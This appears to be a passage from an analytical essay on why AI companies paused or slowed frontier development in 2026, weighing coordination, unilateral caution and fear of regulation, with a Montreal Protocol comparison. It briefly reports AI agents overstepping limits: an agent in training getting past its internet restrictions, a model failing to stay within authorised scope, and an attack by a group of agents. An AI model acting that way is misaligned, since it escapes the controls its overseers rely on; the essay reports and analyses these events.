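OpenAI began a second pause after an agent in training got past its internet restrictions on 20 September, the Press Trust of India reports in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools until it had better safeguards. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

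Neither company made these pauses conditional on what its rivals did. In RAND's model, pausing while rivals keep racing would be a mistake, because one company's restraint averts none of the harm. But a company that stops to repair its own containment can avoid causing an accident, and it may lose only a few weeks. The pauses suggest that companies think their own caution averts some harm, or at least protects them from blame. They don't show that either company would accept a long delay while its rivals continued.

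### "Dario is right"

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. The other was that the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet. He thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He believed an extra year or two would now be far more useful.

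His proposal has three steps. The first gives independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and Anthropic committed to it. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, which may require governments to relax competition law. The third is coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei thought that without this coordination, democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed. Similarly, in Roussel and colleagues' model, a clear leader can pause at a level of danger that would still lead a laggard to race.

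Three of his competitors endorsed the essay within nine hours. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" after about an hour and that Sam Altman agreed 90 minutes later. Altman also promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators. The Indian Express notes that Musk had already called for a pause in an open letter he signed in 2023. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. In July he had proposed a standards body that would test models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*.

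The agreement was looser than it looked. On 13 September Altman wrote that companies didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law to begin. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported independent auditors but didn't want a handful of organisations to control advanced AI. Two days later Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary because companies could be cautious individually. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reports in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

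Others doubted the motives behind the essay. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, their appeal was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies they are supposed to control. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that commercial competition was dangerous but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He objected to letting the industry police itself, even if Amodei's concern was genuine. Altman offered a costlier sign of concern when he said that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, although companies postpone share sales for other reasons too.

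The companies' most concrete promise concerned evaluators, and they only partly kept it. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reported that companies were letting evaluators in but not giving them an employee's full access, partly to protect their intellectual property. Their access matters for joint restraint because Amodei had described these evaluators as the key to verifying any agreement on pace. In his second essay on pacing, he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states might get ahead.

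### Governments agree to audits and talks

President Trump opposed a slowdown. He responded to Amodei's proposal by saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026), an essay on the blog The Algorithmic Bridge. On 26 September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). According to the Algorithmic Bridge essay, the Chinese newspaper Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

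Even so, on 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the two governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the next exchange was due by November. The Center for AI Safety noted that the governments did not agree to slow development.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. In the RAND example, a sceptical country keeps an agreement only if somebody can detect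 a breach and punish it. Auditors might detect breaches of the companies' safety promises, but the accord sets no limit on the pace of AI development for them to check and no legal penalty for a breach.

| Response | Alone or conditional on rivals? | Did it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Sought tools for joint use | No |
| Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | Alone | No, each company chose when to resume |
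| Meta's delay | Alone | No |
| Outside evaluators | Anthropic went first and OpenAI followed | Public promises only |
| Slower progress across the industry | Conditional on other companies and the lead over China | No |
| White House accord | Joint | Not legally |
| US-China channel and dialogue | Joint | No limit on development |

### Which explanation fits?

The replies of 12 September are the best evidence that a public signal changed what companies expected of one another. OpenAI had disclosed its role in the attack 53 days earlier, and Amodei's essay added little new evidence about it, yet three rivals endorsed a slower pace in a single day. Public news similarly lets traders sell together in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model of bubbles.

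However, expectations had begun to change before the essay. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), written on 6 September, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying he expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. The endorsements also required little commitment, so a company that planned to keep racing could have made them too.

The companies' decisions about their own training look more like unilateral caution. OpenAI stopped after its agents misbehaved, restarted its largest run two weeks before Amodei's essay, and stopped again after another failure. Each change followed news about its own systems or safeguards. If OpenAI had been waiting for assurance about its rivals, it would have had more reason to restart in late September than in late August.

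Fear of regulation explains the timing of the endorsements about as well. Congressional elections were 51 days away, legislators were asking the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

Berkowitz also writes that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart, although Chinese developers could read the same reports. This is easier to explain if American developers feared regulation than if the warning persuaded everyone who saw it. But the contrast doesn't settle the question. Chinese developers may have held different beliefs about the risk beforehand, or dismissed the warning because it came from American competitors. Developers who are behind also have less reason to pause.

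One sequence of events can't show which of these explanations is right, because all of them predict much of what happened. Suppose an observer starts by thinking that changed expectations, unilateral caution and fear of regulation are equally likely to explain the endorsements. If the endorsements were 90 per cent likely under the first explanation and 80 per cent likely under each of the others, seeing them would raise the probability of the first only from 33 to 36 per cent. The three causes could also have worked together, since the same incident alarmed developers, legislators and the public. Fudenberg and Koh show that racing and pacing can both be equilibria at the same level of risk, so even a lasting slowdown wouldn't show that anyone's view of the danger had changed.

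### Did the ozone hole bring about the Montreal Protocol?

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protected the ozone layer, looks like a clear case of a public signal leading to joint action. In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments signed the protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals found in refrigerators and spray cans.

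But joint action was already under way. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, the United States had banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, and governments had signed a general agreement to cooperate two months before the discovery of the hole was published. Scientists still disagreed about what caused the hole when diplomats met in Montreal. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the hole therefore had little influence on the talks.

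The United States also had reason to act whatever others did. In a 2007 comparison of the Montreal and Kyoto agreements, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites American government estimates that the country would gain about $1.4 trillion by cutting CFCs on its own, at a cost of $21 billion. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so joining became more attractive as more countries joined. Barrett has argued that these restrictions helped turn the problem into a coordination game.

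Public evidence seems to have mattered more after the signing. In March 1988 a major scientific review tied ozone loss to CFCs, and within weeks DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making them. In 1990 governments agreed to phase them out entirely. Substitutes were also improving, so the evidence wasn't the only cause. The ozone case supports the narrower claim that clear public evidence can strengthen an agreement when its members already have reason to keep it. In September 2026 the American government was refusing to slow down, and the accord it had signed with the companies imposed no legal penalty on any that ignored it.
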